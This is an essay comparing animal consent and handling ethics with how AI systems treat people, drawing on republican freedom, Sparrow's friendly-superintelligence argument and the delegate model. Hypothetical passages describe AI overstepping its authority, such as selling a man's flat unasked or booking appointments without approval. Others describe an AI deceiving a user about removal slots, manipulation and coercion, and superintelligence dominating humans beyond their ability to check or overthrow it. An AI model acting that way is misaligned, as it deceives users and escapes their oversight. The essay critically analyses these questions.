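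An animal may also lack information without being incompetent. Pepper and Healey compare such an animal to a patient whose doctor hasn't yet explained a procedure. She can't yet give valid consent, but she still has the right to decide, so the doctor should inform her. Pepper and Healey think people should do the same for an animal where they can, perhaps by letting it explore a new place before asking it to stay.

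### The stray cat in the snow

Pepper and Healey's case "Invitation declined" shows how much authority they have in mind. Dan is looking after a stray cat called Hubert during a harsh Canadian winter. When he sees Hubert in the yard, he opens the door and calls him in to eat and get warm. Hubert knows he can leave whenever he likes. He usually comes in, but sometimes he prefers to sit in the snow, and Dan leaves him there.

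Dan thinks Hubert would be better off indoors. Outside, a car could hit him, a raccoon could attack him, or he could get frostbite. But Hubert has been in both places and is free to choose either, and as a stray he lives with these dangers every day. Dan has no good reason to doubt his competence. So Dan's opinion about which is better is irrelevant, and Dan would violate Hubert's right by carrying him in.

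Someone who holds the welfare view might also leave Hubert outside, since catching a cat frightens it. But she would be weighing his fear against the frostbite, and on a colder night she might bring him in. Pepper and Healey think Dan shouldn't be weighing anything. Their view also avoids the difficulty that cats pose for London and Heidari's test for paternalism, because Dan can see what Hubert has chosen and doesn't have to guess what he would choose.

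The argument is weakest where it assumes that Hubert understands the risks. He knows what cold feels like and has probably learned to keep away from raccoons. It's less clear that he understands frostbite, or that a cat who has dodged many cars understands that one may kill him. Pepper and Healey accept that his authority has limits, since they would let Dan have him caught and vaccinated against a deadly virus that no cat could understand. If frostbite is also beyond his understanding, Hubert has less authority over where he spends the night than they suppose.

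On this view, an animal's wishes count even where they carry no authority. Struggling against a handler is distressing, and getting what it wants may be good for an animal in itself, so its reluctance can make a minor operation not worth doing.

### Narrower rules from research ethics

Writers on animal research have proposed rules that give animals less authority and are easier to apply. In *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?*, Kantin and Wendler (2015) distinguish two kinds of reason for heeding a refusal. Welfare-based reasons apply to every animal used in research. A struggling mouse is probably distressed, so researchers should take its struggling into account and sometimes stop. Agency-based reasons apply only to animals that value playing an active part in shaping their own lives, which Kantin and Wendler argue is true of chimpanzees, at least. Researchers therefore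 have another reason to respect a chimpanzee's dissent, and should seek its assent when they can.

This position is more cautious than Pepper and Healey's. It gives researchers reasons to heed a refusal, but other reasons might outweigh them. The weightier kind of reason to heed a refusal also applies to far fewer animals. The position is compatible with more than one moral theory. Kantin and Wendler note that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can treat control over one's life as an especially important part of welfare, while someone who believes in rights can treat it as something the individual is owed.

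Fenton (2019), in *A Zoopolean look at animal research ethics*, wants to extend to chimpanzees, macaques and dogs a protection that young children have in research. If a small child is badly distressed at the prospect of a blood draw or fights to get away, and comforting doesn't help, researchers stop the procedure or take the child out of the study. They may continue only if taking part could bring the child a significant benefit not available in any other way. Laboratories often use rewards to train animals to cooperate, and under Fenton's rule, staff could not then restrain an animal that persistently refused.

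To dissent in Fenton's sense, an animal must be able to feel distress, anticipate more of it and show that it is unwanted. It needn't know what research is or that it is free to withdraw. Johnson (2023), in *A New Strategy for Animal Research*, thinks anticipation is too demanding a requirement, because an animal can object to pain it is feeling now. This seems right, since a rat that pulls its paw away from a needle is objecting, whatever it expects to happen next.

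Fenton's rule covers only refusals in research, but in one way it is stronger than Pepper and Healey's. They let people override an animal that cannot understand the situation if there is good reason to. Under Fenton's rule, a macaque that understands nothing about a study can still stop it. The difference makes sense because Hubert's vaccine is for his own good, and he would presumably want it if he understood viruses. The macaque's ignorance of medical research gives nobody a similar reason to continue, since the study isn't for its benefit.

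Existing rules for animal research do not give an animal's refusal this much authority. They are based on the "3Rs", which tell scientists to replace animals where possible, reduce the number they use and refine their methods to cause less suffering. Fenton points out that a scientist could follow all three and still override an animal's refusal because the study was important. Arnason (2020), in *The Emergence and Development of Animal Research Ethics*, uses Robert Nozick's phrase "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" to describe the present arrangement.

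A few research groups already let animals stop taking part in experiments. Johnson describes brain-scanning studies at Emory University in which unrestrained pet dogs could leave the scanner at any time, and tests at two African sanctuaries that chimpanzees and bonobos could end when they liked. The Emory researchers called the dogs' cooperation "assent". Johnson thinks it was closer to acquiescence, which is cooperation without dissent and doesn't require an animal to understand beforehand what taking part involves.

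### Consent by a human proxy

An animal can only accept or refuse what it can foresee. Janssens (2024), in *What Would Miffy Do?*, imagines chimpanzees that happily do simple tasks for treats, unaware that the researchers plan to kill them afterwards and study their brains. They never dissent, because the part they would object to comes after their last chance to refuse. Animals also resist vets who are trying to save their lives.

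Janssens therefore proposes that a well-informed person give or withhold informed consent on the animal's behalf, as relatives do for people who cannot decide for themselves. Handlers would also seek the animal's own assent where possible and watch for dissent. Ideally, the proxy would know the individual animal, be an expert on its species and have no stake in the outcome. Since few people meet all three conditions, several might share the role.

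Evidence from humans gives some reason to worry about proxies. Janssens cites a study of elderly patients in which almost a third of the proxies who believed the patient would refuse gave consent anyway. Owners may be worse proxies for their animals, because they often pay for the treatment or stand to gain from it, and because affection can lead them to keep an animal alive too long or end its life too soon.

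It is also unclear whose decision a proxy is making. Janssens discusses how the philosopher Martha Nussbaum reasoned about neutering her cat. The cat might like to have kittens, but repeated pregnancies are exhausting, and a protective parent who knew that its young could end up in a shelter would probably choose not to have them. Nussbaum concluded that she could imagine the cat agreeing. Janssens has doubts, partly because people have no idea what fertility is like for a cat. The imagined cat also knows about shelters and plans for its unborn young, so its decision is hard to distinguish from a conscientious owner's.

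Janssens counts it as an advantage that a proxy can consider the interests of others, as a generous animal might. This could be dangerous in a laboratory, where a proxy might volunteer an animal for a painful study by assuming a generosity that the animal never showed. The proposal is safer if either the proxy or the animal can stop the study. The proxy could refuse because of the planned killing, which the chimpanzee can't foresee, and the chimpanzee could refuse because of discomfort that the proxy has underestimated.

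### Whether refusal adds anything to welfare

A defender of the welfare view might reply that none of this is new, since a good vet already notices when a dog struggles and counts its distress as a harm. *Toward an integrated ethical review process*, a framework for reviewing animal research, takes the same approach to medicine that an animal refuses, including the psychological effect of overriding the refusal in the "welfare equation".

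Reyes-Illg (2017), in *Respect for Patient Autonomy in Veterinary Medicine*, thinks this leaves something out. She encountered the problem as veterinary director of a new sanctuary for chimpanzees retired from research. The staff wanted the chimpanzees to direct their own lives as far as possible, but the chimpanzees were unlikely to choose veterinary care, even when it would do them good. Reyes-Illg doesn't mind whether people classify autonomy as part of welfare, but she worries that once it is one item on a checklist, keepers will provide a few toys and tick it off, although respecting autonomy means respecting an animal's choices across many parts of its life.

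In their 2025 article, Healey and Pepper describe control over one's body and surroundings as a component of well-being, which makes the welfare view harder to distinguish from their own. A vet who accepted this would have to count a dog's loss of control as a harm, even if the dog wasn't distressed. The two views still differ over exclusion, the idea that an animal's choice within its own domain rules out appeals to the animal's good.

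Suppose Esther is sitting on her bed and won't play. Her companion knows that she needs exercise and is fairly sure that she will enjoy herself once he pushes her into the garden. On the welfare view, even one that counts loss of control as a harm, he should probably push. On Pepper and Healey's view, he should leave her alone. The stakes are small, but a pet's life contains many such moments, and a companion who always pushed when he expected good results would run most of it.

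Exclusion also has a practical advantage that someone could accept without believing in animal rights. The person judging an animal's welfare often has a stake in the answer, so a rule that takes some decisions away from him gives him fewer chances to judge in his own favour. The rule will sometimes give a worse result than a perfect judge would, but the alternative is to rely on handlers, who judge imperfectly.

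### Who decides where an animal is competent

A handler who isn't allowed to override a competent animal's decision can still declare the animal incompetent. Pepper and Healey offer some safeguards. She should know the individual animal rather than rely on what others of its kind have done, and she needs stronger evidence when more is at stake. To override a refusal, she must have good reason, and there must be something important that the animal is by nature unable to understand. But they don't require anyone else to check her judgement.

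A person can also easily redescribe a decision so that an animal is no longer competent to make it. Hubert is competent to choose between snow and a warm kitchen, but not between the kitchen and a street that a snowplough will clear at four in the morning, though it may be the same street on the same night. Someone who wants to bring him in can nearly always find some relevant fact that a cat doesn't know.

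Fenton's rule is less open to this kind of abuse because an observer only has to establish that the animal resisted and kept resisting after someone tried to comfort it. Two observers could usually agree about that. But the rule protects only animals that make their refusal obvious, and an observer could easily mistake a dog that freezes on the examination table for a willing one.

### People, who can also consent

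Pepper and Healey's argument has implications for relations between people, although they don't themselves apply assent and dissent to such relations. An adult human has whatever interest Hubert has in directing his own life, is competent to make many more decisions, and can ask questions when he lacks information. If Dan may not carry Hubert indoors for Hubert's own good, an AI would need a very strong reason to override a competent adult's decision for that adult's own good.

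People can consent as well as be willing, so their willingness is a poorer substitute for permission than an animal's. Suppose an AI notices that a man has been complaining about his stairs and looking at bungalows online. It concludes that he wants to sell his flat, and it may well be right. But he hasn't given it permission to sell, just as the frightened patient who wanted an operation hadn't given her doctor permission to perform it. If the AI makes a series of smaller changes to his affairs and he never objects, he has at most acquiesced, and he may not have noticed the changes.

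The exception for ignorance is more troubling. Dan may override Hubert about the virus because he can't explain it to a cat. A very capable AI's reasons may also be too hard for people to follow. If the same exception applied to people, they would lose authority over one domain after another as the AI improved.

Medicine suggests why it shouldn't apply unchanged. Patients consent to operations without understanding most of what the surgeon knows. They need to understand what he proposes, what it is likely to do to them and what the alternatives are. If he can't make these clear to a competent adult, that doesn't give him the right to operate. People can also decide whether to rely on someone whose reasoning they can't follow, and change their minds if it goes badly. Unlike Hubert, who can't authorise Dan to handle his medical affairs, a person can authorise an AI to handle hers, set limits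 on what it may do and later take the job away from it.

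## The view that kind control is still domination

Suppose Esther's companion never pushes her off her bed. He respects every decision she is competent to make, so Pepper and Healey would not object to how he treats her. But he could start pushing her tomorrow if he felt like it, and nobody would stop him. Some political philosophers think that a person in Esther's position would be unfree even if her companion never pushed her.

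This view belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party. The Romans' main example of an unfree person was the slave, and they held that a slave with a kind master was still a slave, however much the master let him do. Republicans call the master's power over the slave domination, and they define freedom as the absence of domination.

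### Pettit's account of freedom

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has done the most to revive this idea. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes three conditions for domination from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*. One agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

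Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts it as interference to remove an option, attach a penalty to it, misrepresent it or credibly threaten to do any of these. Misrepresentation includes manipulating how someone understands an option, so an AI could interfere in a person's choices without blocking any of them.

Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean roughly "unchecked", not capricious. Someone's power is arbitrary if she can use it or not as she pleases, and nothing forces her to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. So a tax inspector can take people's money without dominating them if they can contest the bill and share control of the government that sends it. A master dominates his slave even if he never interferes, because nothing stops him from interfering when he pleases.

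Pettit compares the slave to a horse with a free rein. The horse goes where it likes, but the rider is still on its back and can take up the reins at any moment, as Shand (2014) points out in *Just Freedom*, a review of Pettit's book of the same name.

Other theories of freedom require less. On Thomas Hobbes's account, people are free as long as nothing prevents them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. Berlin thought that a free person must have every option open, including those the person doesn't want. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that nobody else may have the power to close those options off. Berlin's objection to Hobbes matters for animals because people largely decide what a captive animal gets used to. It would matter even more for people whose AI could shape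 what they wanted, since on Hobbes's account the AI could make them freer by lowering their expectations.

Domination comes in degrees, and Pettit doesn't expect anyone to escape it entirely. He wants people to be secure in their "basic liberties", the choices that matter most for living in their society, such as speaking their minds or changing jobs. They pass his "eyeball test" for being secure enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be afraid or deferential because of the power others have to interfere with them.

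The test is whether someone has good reason to be afraid, whether or not they feel fear. Pettit's example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald wishes her well, but the law gives him power over her, so she depends on his continued goodwill. A calm animal depends on a gentle handler in the same way.

*Being Free Feeling Free* discusses the critics' reply that the probability of interference is what should worry people. Almost anyone might interfere with anyone else, and it seems odd to conclude that everybody is unfree. Pettit answers that someone who already has the power to interfere is different from someone who might acquire it. Both are worrying in proportion to the risk, but only the first dominates, and living under that power is a further reason to object. This answers the charge that everyone dominates everyone, but it doesn't settle how much the further reason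 matters when interference is very unlikely.

### The pets of kind owners

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, is the source of a famous remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Once computers got control, he said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, doesn't mind the idea and has spoken of wanting to be the family pet.

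Sparrow argues that a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would be a disaster for human freedom even if it were friendly. Many people who worry about superintelligence concentrate on how to make it friendly. But a friendly superintelligence could still interfere in people's choices whenever it liked, and nothing would force it to consider their interests. People might be left to do as they pleased, but only as a pet is, for as long as its owner allows it.

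He expects that people would start to behave like pets, too. Dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them, and people would have a similar reason to please an AI in case its attitude changed. They would also find it harder to make plans while wondering how it would react, and they could not face it as equals.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still dominate people even if it interfered only in their interests, just as a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power is compatible with freedom, he says, only if the people subject to it can resist it. An AI might instead ask people what they wanted and carry it out, as a government department carries out the law. Sparrow partly accepts this comparison, since people can use AI as a tool for their own goals. But citizens need more than a government that listens to them. They also need to be able to check it when it fails to convince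 them, and in the last resort to overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could do this to a superintelligent AI, which is why they are so anxious for it to be friendly. Sparrow's argument is convincing here because it relies on an assumption that his opponents already make.

A second objection is that engineers might build the AI so that it never wanted to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican ideas about freedom. He answers that the AI could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would still depend on its will. They would be free only if the AI were unable to act against them, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would really be an agent. Making the AI's motives permanent would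 also make permanent any mistakes it made about people's interests.

This answer is weaker than the first. The difference between an AI that never wants to harm people and one that cannot want to is rather small, and it's strange that people's freedom should depend on it when they couldn't stop either machine. Sparrow's point about mistakes is more useful. People could be wrong about an AI's motives, or it could be wrong about their interests, so they would need their own check on it however well its designers did their work.

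Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

### The same argument applied to God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains why it matters whether Sparrow is right. People board planes although a few crash, because the best and most likely outcome is a safe landing. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, people could refuse to board without knowing the odds. Similarly, if the best outcome of building a superintelligence is a friendly one, and even that would be bad, people already have enough reason not to build any superintelligence.

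Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in steps. People should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, so they should not want one to exist. Luck then replaces the AI with God, whom the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being must also be perfectly good.

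God's goodness doesn't stop God's power from being domination, since Sparrow says that benevolence is not enough. God might consult people before acting, but they couldn't overthrow God if they disagreed, and they could hardly pass the eyeball test. So if Sparrow's argument works, people should want God not to exist, even if they believe that God does. The comparison also weakens one of Sparrow's side arguments. God cannot want to do wrong, yet philosophers of religion don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent, so an AI that could not want to harm people might also be an agent.

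Luck expects many people to reject this conclusion, including some who don't believe in God but wish they could. He suggests that they give up the first step, which is that people should want as much freedom as possible. Instead, he suggests, people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when it was right to do so.

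Luck supports this by imagining two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity develop technologies that gradually corrupt people, until they decide to protect their luxuries by attacking any alien civilisation that might become a rival. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although the AI in it dominates people.

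He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents inevitably dominate their children to some extent. She argues that removing parents' power altogether would deprive children of intimacy and adequate care, so parents should raise them in the least dominating way available.

A superintelligence would resemble God in power, since people could not remove either one, even if it had good intentions. A determined republican could also accept that God dominates people and wish there were no God.

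The parallel is less convincing about goodness. Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas an AI would be good only if its makers had succeeded, and people would have to judge that from its behaviour and from tests. God's existence also isn't up to anyone, but people can choose whether to build a superintelligence, and so whether to create a master. Someone might be glad to live under a perfect God but unwilling to let a company try to build one.

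Luck's two futures support less than they seem to. The AI intervenes to protect the aliens, and republicans already accept laws that stop people from attacking others. The futures therefore don't support letting an AI override people for their own good, as an owner overrides a pet. The AI in the story is also guaranteed to be right. An AI with the same power but worse judgement could stop people from doing something harmless, and they would be just as unable to prevent it.

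Luck acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he doesn't argue that humanity needs a parent. Gheaus's reasoning would apply to AI only if people needed something important that an AI couldn't provide without unchecked power over them. It's not obvious what that would be. A cure for a disease, for example, doesn't seem to require such power.

Luck shows that domination alone can't settle the matter, because a loss of freedom might be worth it in return for something else. Sparrow also grants that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Luck is also not especially confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

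### Who could check an animal's owner

Most animals that live with people have owners who could confine them at will. Canavan (2026), in *Interspecies Freedom*, describes animal welfare as a system of "managed unfreedom", but thinks her cat, Gustav, has some individual freedom. He comes and goes as he pleases, sometimes stays with neighbours and could choose not to return. But he gets into her study when she opens the window, which makes her a doorkeeper in Pettit's sense. The neighbours reduce her power over him, much as another job offer reduces an employer's power, but few animals have neighbours like these.

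Pettit thinks that officials who decide people's rights must serve those people's interests, and that the people must also be able to challenge the decisions. Animals can't do this, and the political theorist Marcel Wissenburg concludes that the best they can hope for is a kind of feudalism, with humans as benevolent lords.

In *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, Allen and von Essen look for an alternative, starting from the work of Frank Lovett and Christian List, who drop the requirement that people be able to challenge decisions themselves. On this view, people are free from domination if the rules serve everyone's interests and a neutral third party enforces them. An inspectorate that could prosecute owners for breaking a welfare code might then free animals from domination.

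Gwilym Blunt objects that this version would approve of an idealised apartheid in which officials sincerely believed that black people were inferior, gave them fewer rights for that reason and had an impartial body enforce the rules. Allen and von Essen therefore want animals to have representatives who can contest the rules as well as see that owners obey them. Animal rights organisations already try to do this.

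One objection is that white people could also have appointed themselves to represent black people under apartheid. Allen and von Essen reply that black people could have spoken for themselves but the system prevented them, whereas animals cannot take part in politics. They think a better comparison is with people who have severe cognitive disabilities. Others may represent them without dominating them, provided that the representatives' claims are open to challenge.

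A law against beating dogs removes some of the owner's domination rather than just moving it to someone else. The owner loses the power to beat the dog, and the inspector who enforces the law doesn't gain it.

Republican theorists have had a similar argument about people. Thomas Simpson objected that if citizens together control the state, then they together dominate each individual. Lovett and Pettit (2019) defended the theory in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, and Pettit has since restated the defence. The defence is that citizens control the state through fixed procedures, such as elections and court cases, which don't enable them to pick on an individual at will. Similarly, the rules of the road enable drivers to avoid collisions but not to join forces to attack cyclists.

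An inspector who can only enforce a welfare code is in much the same position as the drivers. A legislature isn't, because it can rewrite the code, and no animal has a vote. It could repeal a ban within a year of passing it, and the animals' representatives might lose interest or misjudge what animals need. Third-party constraint therefore reduces the owner's domination but leaves animals subject to people in general. This is probably still a great improvement for a dog, because a parliament acts more slowly than an owner who loses her temper.

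The argument for giving animals representatives also depends on the fact that animals can't represent themselves. Competent adults can object for themselves, so having a company or a second AI do all the objecting for them would need some other justification.

### A check that people can operate

Republicans would still object to an AI that treated people well, and even asked their permission, if it could stop asking whenever it chose. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, uses Pettit's early term "antipower" for the power that people need to hold over whoever governs their lives.

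A legal right to switch the AI off might not provide this. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligent system with a limited public role, which human institutions may suspend or dissolve. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate partly because they understand enough of what it does to know when to change it. Rost argues that an override is not enough if the people who hold it are unable to use it in practice, and that the usual republican remedies, such as replacing officials, may fail when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. He thinks republicans need new theory to explain what contesting a decision could mean in that case.

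Rost suggests that several AIs might check one another. This could help, but people who could not overrule all of the AIs would depend on how the AIs dealt with each other.

Still, people need less understanding to stop an agent than to judge everything it does. They can withdraw an AI's access to their bank accounts without matching its reasoning. But they need to notice when something has gone wrong, which may require effective inspection, and be able to act without the AI's cooperation and without losing more than they can bear. The eyeball test suggests that this check is too weak if people have good reason to defer to the AI because they couldn't manage without it.

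Suppose an AI has managed a woman's money for twenty years. It has always done as she asked, and she may dismiss it at any time. But if nobody else knows where her savings are or how to pay her bills, she would be foolish to dismiss it. Her right to do so would be a real check on the AI only if it kept records that she or another adviser could use to take over, and if she could get those records without asking it.

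## The view that an AI is a delegate and not a keeper

On the fourth view, an AI acting for people is a delegate, someone who acts for another person under authority that person gives and can take back. The woman whose savings an AI managed for twenty years had hired it and told it what she wanted. She could ask why it had sold her shares, and she could dismiss it if she had the records. Esther can do none of this with her companion. A keeper manages another creature's life for that creature's good, so on this view keepers' methods are the wrong place to look for rules about delegates.

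Much of good animal handling makes up for abilities that people have and animals lack. A keeper works out what an animal wants from its behaviour because it can't tell her. A vet distracts a cat because he can't give it reasons, and the owner signs the form because the cat can't authorise anything. Inspectors visit farms partly because cattle can't complain. People can state their aims, listen to reasons, give permission, correct mistakes and dismiss whoever keeps making them. It would therefore be wrong for a doctor to distract a competent woman with chocolate and vaccinate her without asking, even though the same technique works well for a cat.

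Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that what one party may do to another depends on their roles. A boss may give orders to an employee, for example, but not the other way round. They imagine a lonely, depressed person who confides in a chatbot and is told that it won't discuss their personal life. This reply seems reasonable from a maths tutor but looks like a fault in a wellness app's mental health screener. In the same way, a keeper may put an overweight bear on a diet without asking it, but an accountant may not cancel a client's restaurant bookings for the sake of her health.

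AI systems also work as tutors and companions. A tutor's authority over an adult pupil comes from the pupil, who asked for a tutor and can leave. This is true even when the tutor withholds an answer, as good tutors sometimes do, although that looks more like the act of a keeper than of a delegate.

### What a delegate owes

The law of agency covers people such as estate agents and brokers. Suppose a woman tells her estate agent to sell her house for at least £400,000. If a buyer offers £395,000, the agent may urge her to take it, but he can't accept it himself, because he has to act within his authority. He has to tell her about the offer, since she would want to know. If the buyer is his brother, he has to tell her that too, because he owes her loyalty and may not secretly serve someone else. If she takes the house off the market, he has to stop, even if he thinks she is being foolish. She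 can usually revoke his authority even after promising not to, although she may then owe him compensation.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asks for something similar in its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its AI models should behave. Its *Model Release Notes* compare the assistant to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The user and the assistant agree on which tasks the assistant may take on, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant repeats the dates and the area for the hotel, proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether it has understood correctly.

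OpenAI forbids the assistant to go beyond the approved scope without new approval, even when it thinks this would be better for the user. A delegate differs most from a keeper in this respect, because a keeper's authority over an animal rests largely on the animal's interests. If a user has fallen out with a colleague, the assistant may suggest how to make peace, but it may not message the colleague without the user's approval.

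OpenAI also has rules for the other duties. The assistant should explain side effects clearly, with the main points first and a detailed record for anyone who asks. It may not pursue revenue for OpenAI, so if a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan, it should point out that the free one may be enough. Every scope has a time limit, after which the assistant does nothing until someone confirms a new one. If it passes work to other AI systems, they must also obey a request to stop.

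Permission can become meaningless if an agent asks for it too often. OpenAI warns that a user who has to confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of confirming everything. She would then be acquiescing, much as Johnson thought the dogs in the brain scanner were, even though she would have formally authorised each step.

Loyalty is harder, because an AI usually has more than one principal. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude distinguishes three: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. OpenAI ranks the instructions of a product's developer above those of its user. A developer may tell the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and a user who asks for its opinion may not know that the developer has switched off its usual neutrality. Earp and colleagues call such relationships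 "layered", because a company shapes what passes between the person and the AI.

An estate agent who also took instructions from the buyer would have to tell the seller. The user of such a product has a delegate with another, more senior client, whom she may never have heard of. This doesn't make the AI her keeper, but she can't treat its advice as coming from a delegate that works only for her.

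### Five kinds of influence

A delegate may try to change its principal's mind, and some ways of doing so are better than others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a study mostly by researchers at Google, distinguishes five kinds of influence.

| Kind of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Appeals to a person's reason, for instance by giving reasons | An assistant explains that exercise is good for the heart |
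| Manipulation | Typically bypasses a person's reasoning, by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases | A fitness assistant keeps a user training by playing on worries about his body and leaving out the risks of overdoing it |
| Deception | Aims to make a person believe something false | An assistant built to please its user makes itself seem more helpful than it is |
| Coercion | Makes a person act against their choice, or leaves them no acceptable alternative | A system blackmails someone |
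| Exploitation | Takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances | An online casino offers free bets to gambling addicts whose cursor movements suggest that they are about to leave |

Some philosophers count deception as a kind of manipulation, and others count manipulation as a kind of deception. People generally know when someone is coercing them, whereas manipulation often works because they don't know it is happening.

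Gabriel and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a traveller in the desert who has plenty of water and charges a man dying of thirst a high price for it. The man is better off for buying the water, but the traveller has still exploited him. So between people, leaving the other party better off isn't enough to make influence legitimate.

Rational persuasion is usually unobjectionable because it respects a person's ability to decide. But some choices, such as becoming a parent, change what a person values, and nobody can know beforehand what the new life will be like. Gabriel and colleagues cite the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, who argues that people have a right to find out for themselves who such a choice will make them, and that even someone else's sound argument can interfere with this. OpenAI seems to have a similar concern. It says that when a user asks whether to leave her boyfriend,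 the assistant should help her think about what has changed rather than answer for her. That may be too cautious, since people have always asked their friends this question and expected an answer. A delegate that gave its opinion only when asked would probably respect Akhlaghi's right well enough.

### Rules against manipulating people

OpenAI forbids its assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Such steering can include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and emphasising some viewpoints over others.

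The words "of its own" seem to leave room for an AI that steers people purely for their benefit. Other rules narrow that gap. The assistant should support a user's thinking without trying to influence the conclusion, and it may not tell white lies. For example, it may not assure a user who has cheated on his girlfriend that she will forgive him. But a developer can override the honesty rule with an explicit instruction. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. The changes it listed when it updated the document in August 2026 concern matters such as conversations with teenagers and questions that rest on false premises, not steering.

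Anthropic published its current approach in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes a move from a simple list of rules to teaching the model how to think. Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's capacity to reason, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic takes this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. The Decoder quotes an instruction to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

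European law is narrower. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The European Parliament's 2023 draft, which Gabriel and colleagues quote, included vulnerabilities that come from someone's personality. The final law covers only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

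An amendment that came into force in July 2026 raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten. It rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The two additions concern systems that generate or alter realistic images and video. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) dates the additions to 2 December 2026.

Article 5's requirement of significant harm puts the law closer to the welfare view than to the delegate view. An AI that tricked a man into taking up swimming would probably be legal if the swimming did him good. Legislators may have had sensible reasons for this, since a ban on all manipulation would be hard to enforce and might catch a lot of ordinary advertising. But a company could comply with the law and still sell an AI that acts as a keeper.

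### Influence that nobody notices

Good handlers guide animals almost without the animals noticing. A steer walks on calmly when the handler stays at the edge of its flight zone, and ideally a cat sleeps or eats through its injection.

If the cat noticed the needle, it would gain only fear, because it couldn't ask what the needle was for or decide to risk the disease instead. A person who notices that someone is steering her can ask for the reason, judge it, and object. Hiding the influence takes that chance away from her, while the cat loses nothing it could have used. The skill of influencing others unnoticed, which makes someone a good stockman, would therefore make an AI a bad delegate, even if the AI never steered anyone wrong.

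This can't mean that all unnoticed influence on people is wrong. Road engineers in Germany have painted lines across motorways, spaced closer and closer together as drivers approach a dangerous stretch. Drivers feel as if they are speeding up, so they slow down. Gabriel and colleagues mention the lines as a supposedly benign case, though the lines are much like something Grandin might do to a cattle chute. Yet few drivers would mind learning about them. Drivers want to avoid a crash as much as the engineers want them to, anyone can see the lines, and a sign explaining them wouldn't defeat their purpose.

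The fitness assistant couldn't do the same. "We are showing you this because you worry about your looks" would be an honest label, and it would probably end the training session. So one useful test is whether an AI could tell the person what it was doing, and why, without spoiling the effect or giving her reason to object. The test is imperfect because people may know that something is influencing them without knowing how it affects them, and they would learn very little from a sentence in the terms of service.

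People can also ask for influence that they won't notice at the time. A man trying to save money might tell his AI to keep shopping offers out of his sight. Gabriel and colleagues think assistants may plausibly use such arrangements to help people with long-term fitness or financial goals. The man knew the reason before the steering began, and he can cancel the arrangement.

### An AI that wants its user to see a doctor

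Suppose a woman mentions to her AI that a mole on her back has changed shape, then asks it to plan her week. The AI thinks she should see a doctor, but she is busy, and it expects her to put off the visit.

The AI could argue with her by saying that most changing moles turn out to be harmless, but some are melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that doctors can usually cure if they remove it early. It could also offer to find an appointment. She might answer that she is moving house on Thursday and will go next week, or that a doctor looked at the mole last month. The second answer would show that the AI had been wrong about what she needed, and it would have found this out only by arguing.

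The AI could also rearrange her options by putting "see doctor" at the top of the list, leaving Tuesday morning conspicuously empty and scheduling her other errands near the surgery. Some of this is unavoidable because every list has an order, and a possible cancer is a good reason to put the doctor first. If the AI says that it put the appointment first because of the mole, she can move it. But the AI would be deceiving her if, to leave her time for the doctor, it falsely said that the removal company had no free slots before Friday. Booking the appointment without asking would not involve a lie, but it would go beyond the plan she asked for.

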